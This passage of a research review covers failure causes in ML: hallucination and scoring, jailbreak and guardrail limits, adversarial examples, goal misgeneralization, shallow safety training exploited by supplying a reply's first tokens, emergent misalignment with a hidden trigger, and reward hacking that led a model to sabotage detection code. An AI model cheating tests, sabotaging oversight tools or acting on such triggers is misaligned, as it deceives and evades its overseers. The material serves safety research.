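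Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version without questions or abstentions. They noted that a model that gives every string some probability will obviously hallucinate sometimes, so the rate is what matters. *Innovation* (2026) examines the limits of their bound on this rate. The bound's error term grows with the size of the training text, so for a large enough text the bound becomes vacuous unless one adds an assumption about how the probabilities are distributed.

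The theorem gives only a minimum error rate. Most capital cities appear many times in the training text, so the bound for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The titles of books and articles also tend to appear in several places, so the bound for them should be low too, but models have often invented titles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*). This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after the errors had been observed.

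"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives better evidence for a similar diagnosis of miscounted letters. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models read text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. More data is therefore an obvious remedy for false statements that come from missing data, but not for those that come from an unsuitable model.

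### Whether a model may abstain

A language model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. This is the simplest objection to several writers' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues make it themselves. They describe a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers what it can look up or calculate and otherwise replies "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. Their lower bound applies only to models that stay calibrated in the sense of δ, and training after pretraining can change this calibration.

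A system that declines most questions is of little use. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) on the conflict between avoiding invalid output and covering everything valid. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text. Under this theory, a model can avoid making false statements, but only by declining to answer some questions.

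### How grading rewards guessing

Language models still guess when they could abstain, even after developers have trained them further to be accurate. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this kind of scoring, and the other gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

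OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, the older model is slightly better, although it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

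The right deduction depends on how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). A model that is right with probability q then expects to score

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above 0 exactly when q is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for t = 0.9 it is 9.

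Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals: to state the penalty in the question, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. The penalty determines whether a model should answer at 30% confidence or only at 90%, so no imperfect model is best for every penalty when the penalty is unstated. Stating it allows one model to adapt to any penalty.

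### A test of the remedy

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models with the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table gives the average score per question, without the check and then with it.

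| Model | Wrong answers cost nothing | Wrong answers cost 1, unstated | Wrong answers cost 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who wants to rank first has a reason to leave it out. With a penalty of 1, the check raises every score. This difference supports the claim about incentives. But the check raises scores at least as much when the penalty is unstated, so most of the benefit comes from having a penalty rather than stating it. Stating the penalty also helps by itself, since every model without the check scored higher once the question mentioned it.

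Under the harsher penalties, where a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points and the question included this rule, all four models without the check scored below zero. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. A scoring rule that makes it optimal to abstain below a confidence of t cannot make a model's confidence accurate.

The experiment also did not involve any training. It measured which of two procedures scores higher, but did not test whether models would hallucinate less if developers optimised them for the new scores. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions even though it was developed while the usual benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so grading alone does not determine how often a model guesses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and that real users rarely state how confident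 they want an answer to be.

### Behaviours that training makes rare

Language models can hallucinate without an attacker, so the average rate of hallucination is a reasonable measure of the problem. An average is less useful for harmful requests, because people search for the prompts that get past a model's refusals. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part with distinguishable outputs. It proves that if safety training reduces the weight of the badly behaved part without removing it, some prompts will still bring out the bad behaviour, with a probability that increases with prompt length.

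Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, make a simpler argument. They assume that safety training only changes the probabilities of a model's possible outputs and never reduces any of them to zero. It follows immediately that any harmful output that was possible before the training is still possible after it. This establishes very little, because a harmful reply counts as possible whether its probability is one in ten or one in 10³⁰. Kalai and Vempala's remark about hallucination, that the rate is what matters, also applies here.

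Dutt and colleagues also measured the share of harmful outputs, which fell as filters examined more candidates and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by keywords, which can flag a harmless reply, so the plateau may partly reflect measurement errors.

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues is more informative because it shows how a rare behaviour can become likely. It assumes that the badly behaved part of the model survives safety training in a form that a prompt can single out. Only experiments can establish whether this is true of real models, since it depends on how deeply safety training changes them.

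### Guardrails and filters

Developers also add guardrails to models, which are rules, filters and classifiers that block unacceptable requests or replies. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that any finite set of guardrails will let some unacceptable prompt through, even when the model accepts prompts only up to a fixed length. His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem and assumes only that an organisation has a policy about unacceptable prompts and enforces it by computation. The proof has since appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

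Taken literally, the conclusion is too strong. A single rule that blocks every prompt is a finite set of guardrails, and no prompt gets past it. Such a system is as useless as a model that always replies "I don't know". The hallucination theorem accounts for that model through δ, but Vassilev's theorem does not require the system to remain useful. The proof in his preprint also has a gap. It concerns true statements, which a checker cannot verify, about the length of the shortest program that outputs a forbidden prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length.

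Vassilev's informal argument about language is more persuasive. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A filter that receives only the text must treat all three alike, so it will either refuse the two legitimate users or help the thief. More rules about wording cannot solve this problem, because the filter lacks information about the person asking.

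Dutt and colleagues report that Ball and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to construct cases in which no efficient filter can tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, although a more powerful model behind the filter can. These cases are artificial, like the classification tasks that Bubeck and colleagues built from pseudorandom generators. They rule out a guarantee covering every possible model and request, but do not show that ordinary harmful requests are hard to recognise.

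### The cost of finding the prompt

A proof that a harmful prompt exists doesn't show how hard the prompt is to find. Every password-protected account has a string that opens it, but people still rely on passwords. If the password is 20 random letters, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take more than 600 billion years. Garg and colleagues' signed inputs are similar in that adversarial examples exist, but no efficient attacker can find them. Guardrails with one equally hard-to-find weakness would be consistent with Vassilev's theorem and still be secure in practice.

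Current guardrails are much weaker than that, but the evidence for this comes from attacks on real systems, not from these theorems. Vassilev stresses that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing prompts. He concludes that defenders should search for harmful prompts before attackers do, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Help Net Security quotes him as saying the aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources."

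This is sensible advice, though each such update is a patch in the sense used earlier. After one prompt is blocked, an attacker may have to start again or may only need to change a few words. A theory could help by establishing the minimum effort needed to find another prompt that works, as cryptographers do for forging signatures under stated assumptions. Vassilev's theorem provides no such minimum, so defenders have to estimate the effort by attacking their own systems.

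## Laboratory experiments that isolate a cause

The theorems establish which causes of failure are possible. Researchers find out which of these operate in a trained network by changing one thing about the data, the network or the training and checking whether the failure changes with it. This is easier in a toy network or a video game, where they control everything, than in a large language model, where one change in training can have many effects.

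### Fragile patterns that carry real information

In the example with 10,000 weak features, the classifier was fragile because it relied on patterns that were faint but informative. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether networks do the same with photographs. They call any number computed from an input a feature. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if

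E[ y·f(x) ] > 0,

where E is the average over the training distribution, so f tends to have the same sign as the label. The feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful, but an adversary can reverse it. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, because both lower the loss.

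The main experiment used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and had four steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on the normal photographs.
2. For each training photograph, pick a target class and change the photograph slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the changed photograph with the target class. To a person, the new training set is full of mistakes, such as an obvious dog with the label "cat".
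4. Train a new network on this set and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

When the researchers picked the target classes at random, the new network got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. When they instead used a fixed rule, which for example assigned every dog the target class "cat", the new network got 43.7% right.

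The result for the fixed rule is more surprising, because a network that had learned only what people can see would have learned to call dogs "cat" and got almost every ordinary photograph wrong. To recognise real cats, the network must have learned from the tiny changes, so those changes must contain patterns that real cats also have. Accuracy was higher still on a reduced version of ImageNet, at 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

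*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether an attack that pushes a photograph towards "cat" might also add a faint trace of the features that people use to recognise cats. With random targets, the visible content is otherwise unrelated to the label, so even a faint trace could teach the network something. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target set using ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy, so robust features may account for a good part of the 63.3%. On the fixed-rule set it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because there the visible content points to the wrong class. The 43.7% is therefore the main evidence for non-robust features.

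Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, using a training set from which they had tried to remove the fragile patterns. They started with a network made robust by adversarial training. For each photograph, they altered a second, unrelated one until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it had to the first. They then gave the altered image the first photograph's label. A new network given only ordinary training on these images was accurate and fairly robust. As a control, they built another set in the same way, but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. Training on it gave good accuracy but almost no robustness.

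The training procedure was the same in both cases, so the difference in robustness came from the data. This supports the fifth candidate cause, that the objective never specified what the designers wanted. They wanted a classifier that relies on what people see, but the loss rewarded any pattern that predicts the label. Building the robust training set required a network that was already robust, so the experiment does not provide an easy fix.

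Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile patterns. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

### Adversarial examples without such patterns

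Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have a different origin. An ordinary attack changes a photograph so as to lower a network's loss for the wrong class. Nakkiran's attack does this too, but it also tries to keep ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, on the right answer. It minimises

L(f, x, wrong class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, right class),

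where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the ordinary attack (99.6%). But when Nakkiran tried the changed photographs on a freshly trained network, they produced the intended error only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment, giving each photograph the label of the next class in the list. With ordinary attacks, the newly trained network labelled 23.7% of normal test photographs correctly. With the non-transferring attacks, it labelled 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the label of the next class. It had learned to give the visible content the wrong labels, as one would expect if the tiny changes contained almost nothing that real members of the target class share.

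A second experiment produced a fragile network from data with no fragile patterns. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values scaled from −1 to +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after a single pass through the data. After it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image.

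Here the network became fragile by memorising wrong labels, much as the law of robustness would suggest, and a different stopping rule prevents this. That points to the fourth cause, a training procedure that leads away from an attainable robust solution. The fifth cause also contributes, because fitting the wrong labels lowered the loss.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the other kinds would not solve the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, since attacks without shared patterns do not transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises the further question of whether patterns extracted from networks trained on labels count as useful features at all.

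Besides describing known failures, the account of Ilyas and colleagues implies that a network could learn from apparently mislabelled photographs. Few people would have guessed this, and the experiment confirmed it. But the account does not predict which patterns a network will use or what share of its errors under attack those patterns will cause.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

Superposition, the packing of many features into few dimensions, is a property of the network, unlike non-robust features, which are a property of the data. Suppose a network receives four numbers, each measuring the evidence for one class, and must compress them into two numbers before naming the class with the most evidence. It can store the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4. This works well as long as the two classes in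 each pair rarely have evidence at the same time.

If an input has evidence of 0.60 for class 1, 0.50 for class 2 and none for the others, the network correctly answers 1. An adversary then lowers the evidence for class 1 by 0.04 and raises the evidence for classes 2 and 3 by 0.04 each. Class 1 still has the most evidence, with 0.56 against 0.54 for class 2. But the network scores class 1 at 0.56 − 0.04 = 0.52 and class 2 at 0.54, so it answers 2. The evidence for class 3 is irrelevant to the choice between 1 and 2, but it lowers the network's score for class 1 because classes 1 and 3 share a dimension.

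In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on tasks of this kind and varied the number of classes per dimension. The table shows the share of inputs the networks still classified correctly under attack.

| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
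|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The table largely rules out any added difficulty from having more classes as the explanation. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%. When every class had its own dimension, the researchers failed in all 1,000 attempts to change the network's answer without also changing the right answer.

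They could also predict the form of the attacks. If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to score classes j and k, the most efficient way to raise k's score relative to j's is to change the input in proportion to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). Standard attacks, which do not use this formula, found changes whose cosine similarity with the predicted direction was between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions scored 0).

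The arrangement of the features also determined whether attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When some classes tended to occur together in a pattern that covered the whole set, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Gorton and Lewis instead varied superposition by changing how often features appeared in the training data. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can pack more of them in, because they seldom interfere. The researchers trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in anywhere from 10% to 100% of inputs. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed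 opposite pairs. Adversarial training in turn reduced superposition in these networks, so the influence ran both ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that vulnerability in toy networks more than triples as superposition forms.

Superposition is thus enough to make a toy network fragile, but the evidence from image classifiers is much less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, so that the network had to represent ten classes in 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. With two dimensions, the pattern of the attacks correlated strongly with the theory's prediction (0.89). With ten, the correlation fell to 0.16. But the attacks worked about equally well at every width. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while accuracy without attacks rose from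 57.6% to 89.1%.

Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that fragility does not simply reflect a network's limited capacity. Giving each class its own dimension in the last layer, as the wide network does, also provided almost no protection. The narrow network withstood the attack on 20% of the images it normally gets right, and the wide network on 15%. Superposition in the last layer affected which attack was easiest, but the wide network must have had another weakness that was just as easy to exploit. That weakness could still be superposition in an earlier layer, which the experiment did not control.

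Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly in ResNet18 either, because nobody has a way to do so in a network of that kind. Instead, they compared versions of the network that had received different amounts of adversarial training. They estimated superposition in each version from how well a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to separate the mixed features, could reconstruct its internal activity. Reconstruction was better for the more robust versions, which would make sense if they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that nobody has tested the alternatives.

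In the toy networks, this evidence supports the fourth cause, because the architecture forces features to interfere and a wider architecture avoids the interference. The averaging networks in the proofs about gradient descent were fragile for a similar reason. Training can also create the bottleneck without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues removed that layer and increased weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the predicted pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79. For large image classifiers, superposition remains a plausible explanation after the fact until someone can reduce it throughout a network and measure the effect on robustness.

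### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Video games let researchers change what a training environment reveals about the goal without changing the reward. In the CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues distinguished the agent's habit of running past the coin to the end of the level from incompetence by counting how often it reached the end without the coin separately from how often it died or got stuck. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it slightly less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so the coin influenced them a little.

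The researchers then trained a series of agents that differed only in how often the coin was placed at random. Agents that saw more random placements ran past the coin less often, which is good evidence that the coin's fixed position caused the failure. "Go right" is the researchers' description of what the agent learned, and other descriptions fit the same behaviour. For example, the agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and it took further tests to favour "go right" over that explanation.

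Langosco and colleagues also tested what an agent does when training supports two goals equally well. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, although colour and shape had been equally reliable in training. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers meant to reward, which the training had left open. The fourth and fifth causes therefore operate together, since the data did not specify the goal and the training procedure produced a preference for colour.

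In another maze, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

More varied training helps, but nobody can yet say in advance how much variety an agent needs. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level would later follow the coin to any position. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute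 goals that are simpler than the intended one or that offer more frequent rewards. That explanation fits all of these cases but is too general to predict the result of a new one.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the causal account to design a fix. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner earns at least 0.999 on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may never correct it. The method instead uses regret, the difference between what the agent earns in a maze and what the best agent would earn there. In the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, the agent's regret can be close to 1. An adversary that picks mazes to maximise regret will therefore keep choosing those mazes until the agent learns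 to go to the cheese.

If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, its average reward is provably within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes. In experiments with grid mazes, existing regret-based methods produced the wrong goal less often than ordinary training on random mazes. These methods did not always find the solution the theorem describes, so they still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

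The repair makes better use of rare evidence, but it depends on the developer being able to generate situations where the two goals differ and the reward is correct. A simulator can easily create such a situation by moving a piece of cheese. But if a condition holds throughout training and fails only in deployment, as in the "saferous" example, the adversary would have no such situations to choose from.

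### Safety training that changes only the first few words

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared these probabilities in models before and after safety training. The training had changed them a great deal for the first few tokens of a reply and very little after that. The researchers also made base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with a refusal such as "I cannot". The base models then produced far fewer harmful replies. Much of what safety training added seems to be a tendency to open with a refusal.

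This explains why attackers do well when they can write the start of the reply. If the reply begins with a few words of agreement, the model has passed the point where safety training had most of its effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. Attacks that supplied only the first four tokens of the reply succeeded 47.5% of the time.

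Bach and colleagues also propose a reason why safety training is so shallow. The loss for a reply of T tokens is a sum with one term per token:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t. An early token is part of the context for every later term, so parameters that affect it receive a training signal from many terms at once. A late token affects few terms besides its own. Bach and colleagues argue that its signal also grows weaker because it has to pass through a longer context. On this account, safety training runs out of signal before it can change the later parts of a reply.

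To test the consequences, they ran the base model alongside the trained one. At each step they found the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the trained model did, and lowered the trained model's scores for them in proportion to the difference. If the base model scored a token at 5 and the trained model at 4, a full-strength penalty would reduce the trained model's score to 3. The success rate of the four-token attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most measures of general ability changed by at most a point or two. Building the same correction into training reduced the success rate of attacks by between 48% and 98% across several Llama and Qwen models.

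These large effects support the claim that safety training changes the later tokens too little, but they are weaker evidence that fading signals are the cause. The penalty extends whatever change safety training has made, so a change from 5 to 4 continues to 3. It should therefore help whatever the reason for the original change being small. Bach and colleagues also treat the number of tokens that the base model favours as a sign of incomplete learning, but this count is hard to interpret. In replies to harmful requests it was about 45 at the start and 35 later, so it was highest where safety training had supposedly changed the model most. They attribute the early tokens to competition between the two models and only the later ones to weak signals, which looks like an explanation fitted to the result. Their comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 trained one, so some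 of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training.

A simpler explanation is that the training data lacks replies that start badly and recover. If nearly all the refusals in the data start with words like "I cannot", a base model can already predict how they continue, so training has little left to change. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a harmful opening gives way to a refusal, and the models became much harder to attack by supplying the first few words of a reply. That result favours the fifth cause, whereas fading signals would be an instance of the fourth, though both could be true. Researchers could test them separately by strengthening the signal for later tokens without changing the examples, and checking whether that alone makes safety training deeper.

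### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of training can also spread much further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

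Fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough by itself. In the most informative control, the assistant's code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. That model did not become misaligned either. The misalignment therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant, which was deceiving its users in the original examples and helping them in the control.

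The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers almost only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found little wrong.

The training examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "harm the user". The data did not favour the broader rule, so the model's partial adoption of it must reflect inductive bias, including what the model learned in pretraining about the kinds of people who behave this way. This supports the fourth cause, although the fifth also applies, since the examples never showed the assistant behaving well in other situations. The explanation is mostly after the fact. It accounts for the results of the controls but does not predict a rate of 20% rather than 2% or 80%. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on a closely related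 question, whether theory can bound how fast a model forgets its safety constraints during further fine-tuning.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Researchers had designed the insecure code dataset to be bad. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the same effect in a setting closer to how companies train their models. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For instance, a model asked to write a working program might make the test software stop early and report success.

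The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where the tricks would work. As they expected, it learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

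The control with the computer security class suggests that the harm depends on whether the model learns to associate cheating with wrongdoing. The researchers tested this by adding a line to the training instructions saying that exploiting the scoring was acceptable for these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

Of the language-model experiments, this one gives the best evidence that explaining the cause of a failure can lead to a fix. The tasks, the reward and the amount of cheating were nearly the same with and without the extra line, so the cheating itself cannot explain most of the spread. Counting the bad examples in training would not have led anyone to try telling the model that cheating was allowed.

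The repair does nothing to stop the cheating itself, which is a failure of the fifth kind because the scoring rewarded something other than a working program. It also left between a tenth and a quarter of the broader misalignment in place. And a developer has to know which kind of cheating to expect before writing the instruction, which is much easier in an experiment where the researchers taught the model the tricks themselves.

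## Measurements across many models: whether more data and compute remove the failures

Researchers use laboratory experiments to look for the cause of one failure at a time. However, larger models, more data and more computation have improved most ordinary measures of performance without any theory of robustness. If they also reduce failures under adversarial attack and distribution shift, developers could wait for further scaling instead of diagnosing each failure. Researchers test whether scale reduces these failures by measuring many models and looking for a trend.

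### New photographs for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test photographs for almost ten years, so high scores might have reflected designs tuned to those particular photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by repeating the procedures that had produced CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took 2,000 and 10,000 new photographs from the same sources and gave labellers the same instructions. Every model did worse on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet results lie close to the line

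new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A model with 70% accuracy on the old photographs therefore gets about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% gets about 68.6%. Later models gained slightly more on the new photographs than on the old, and the ranking of the models barely changed. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old photographs, later models would have gained less on the new ones than on the old.

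Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the extra difficulty to a bias in how the photographs were selected. The new test set was meant to match the old one in how often labellers agreed that a photograph showed its class. But each photograph's measured rate depended partly on chance, and because the new photographs came from a pool of lower average quality, a high measured rate was more likely to overstate the true one. After correcting for this, 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of fragility than it first appeared, but the close fit to a line still needs an explanation.

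### Accuracy before and after a shift

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift. They replaced each accuracy p by Φ⁻¹(p), the transformation that also appears in the theorem about two spheres, because percentages cannot follow a straight line all the way to 0 or 100. On ImageNet, the top model on the old photographs scored 82.9% on those and 72.2% on the new ones, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 56.5% and 44.0%. On the transformed scale, a line through these two models predicts that an older type of classifier, which scored 35.1% on the old photographs, would score 25% on the new ones, close to its actual score of 24.1%.

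The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Data after the shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later re-collection of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The new photographs of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated pictures of objects | The same with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
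| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, models trained on 1% to 80% of the data lie on the same line, as do large and small networks and methods that predate deep learning. More data from the same source therefore improves accuracy after the shift, but only as much as expected from the improvement before it. This relationship is much tighter than theory requires, since the bound of Ben-David and colleagues allows two models with the same error before a shift to have very different errors after it.

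Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in slides of breast cancer tissue. Among those with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data also failed to hold for photographs with added Gaussian noise and for one way of dividing the wildlife data.

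The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with digits and satellite images in which the training data contained a misleading cue and many wrong labels. The models with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy after the shift. On the satellite images, stopping training before the model fitted the wrong labels restored the usual relationship, much as early stopping kept Nakkiran's network robust.

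Many benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such reversals because, as *Spawrious* (2023) points out, most of the popular ones do not reverse a misleading cue between training and testing. In the satellite data, for example, label frequencies differ between Africa and other regions, but the main difference between the training and test images is that the test images are several years newer. A model that relies on region can therefore still do well.

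### Methods designed for shift

More data moves a model along the line, but a better training method might move it above the line. Researchers have proposed many such methods, including invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that work equally well in every training environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including ordinary training, on DomainBed, a set of seven benchmarks. Ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods when it was carefully implemented and tuned.

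Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that a method's results depend heavily on how researchers choose its settings. Choosing the settings that work best in the new environment requires labels from that environment, which a developer would not have. They therefore regard a method as incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

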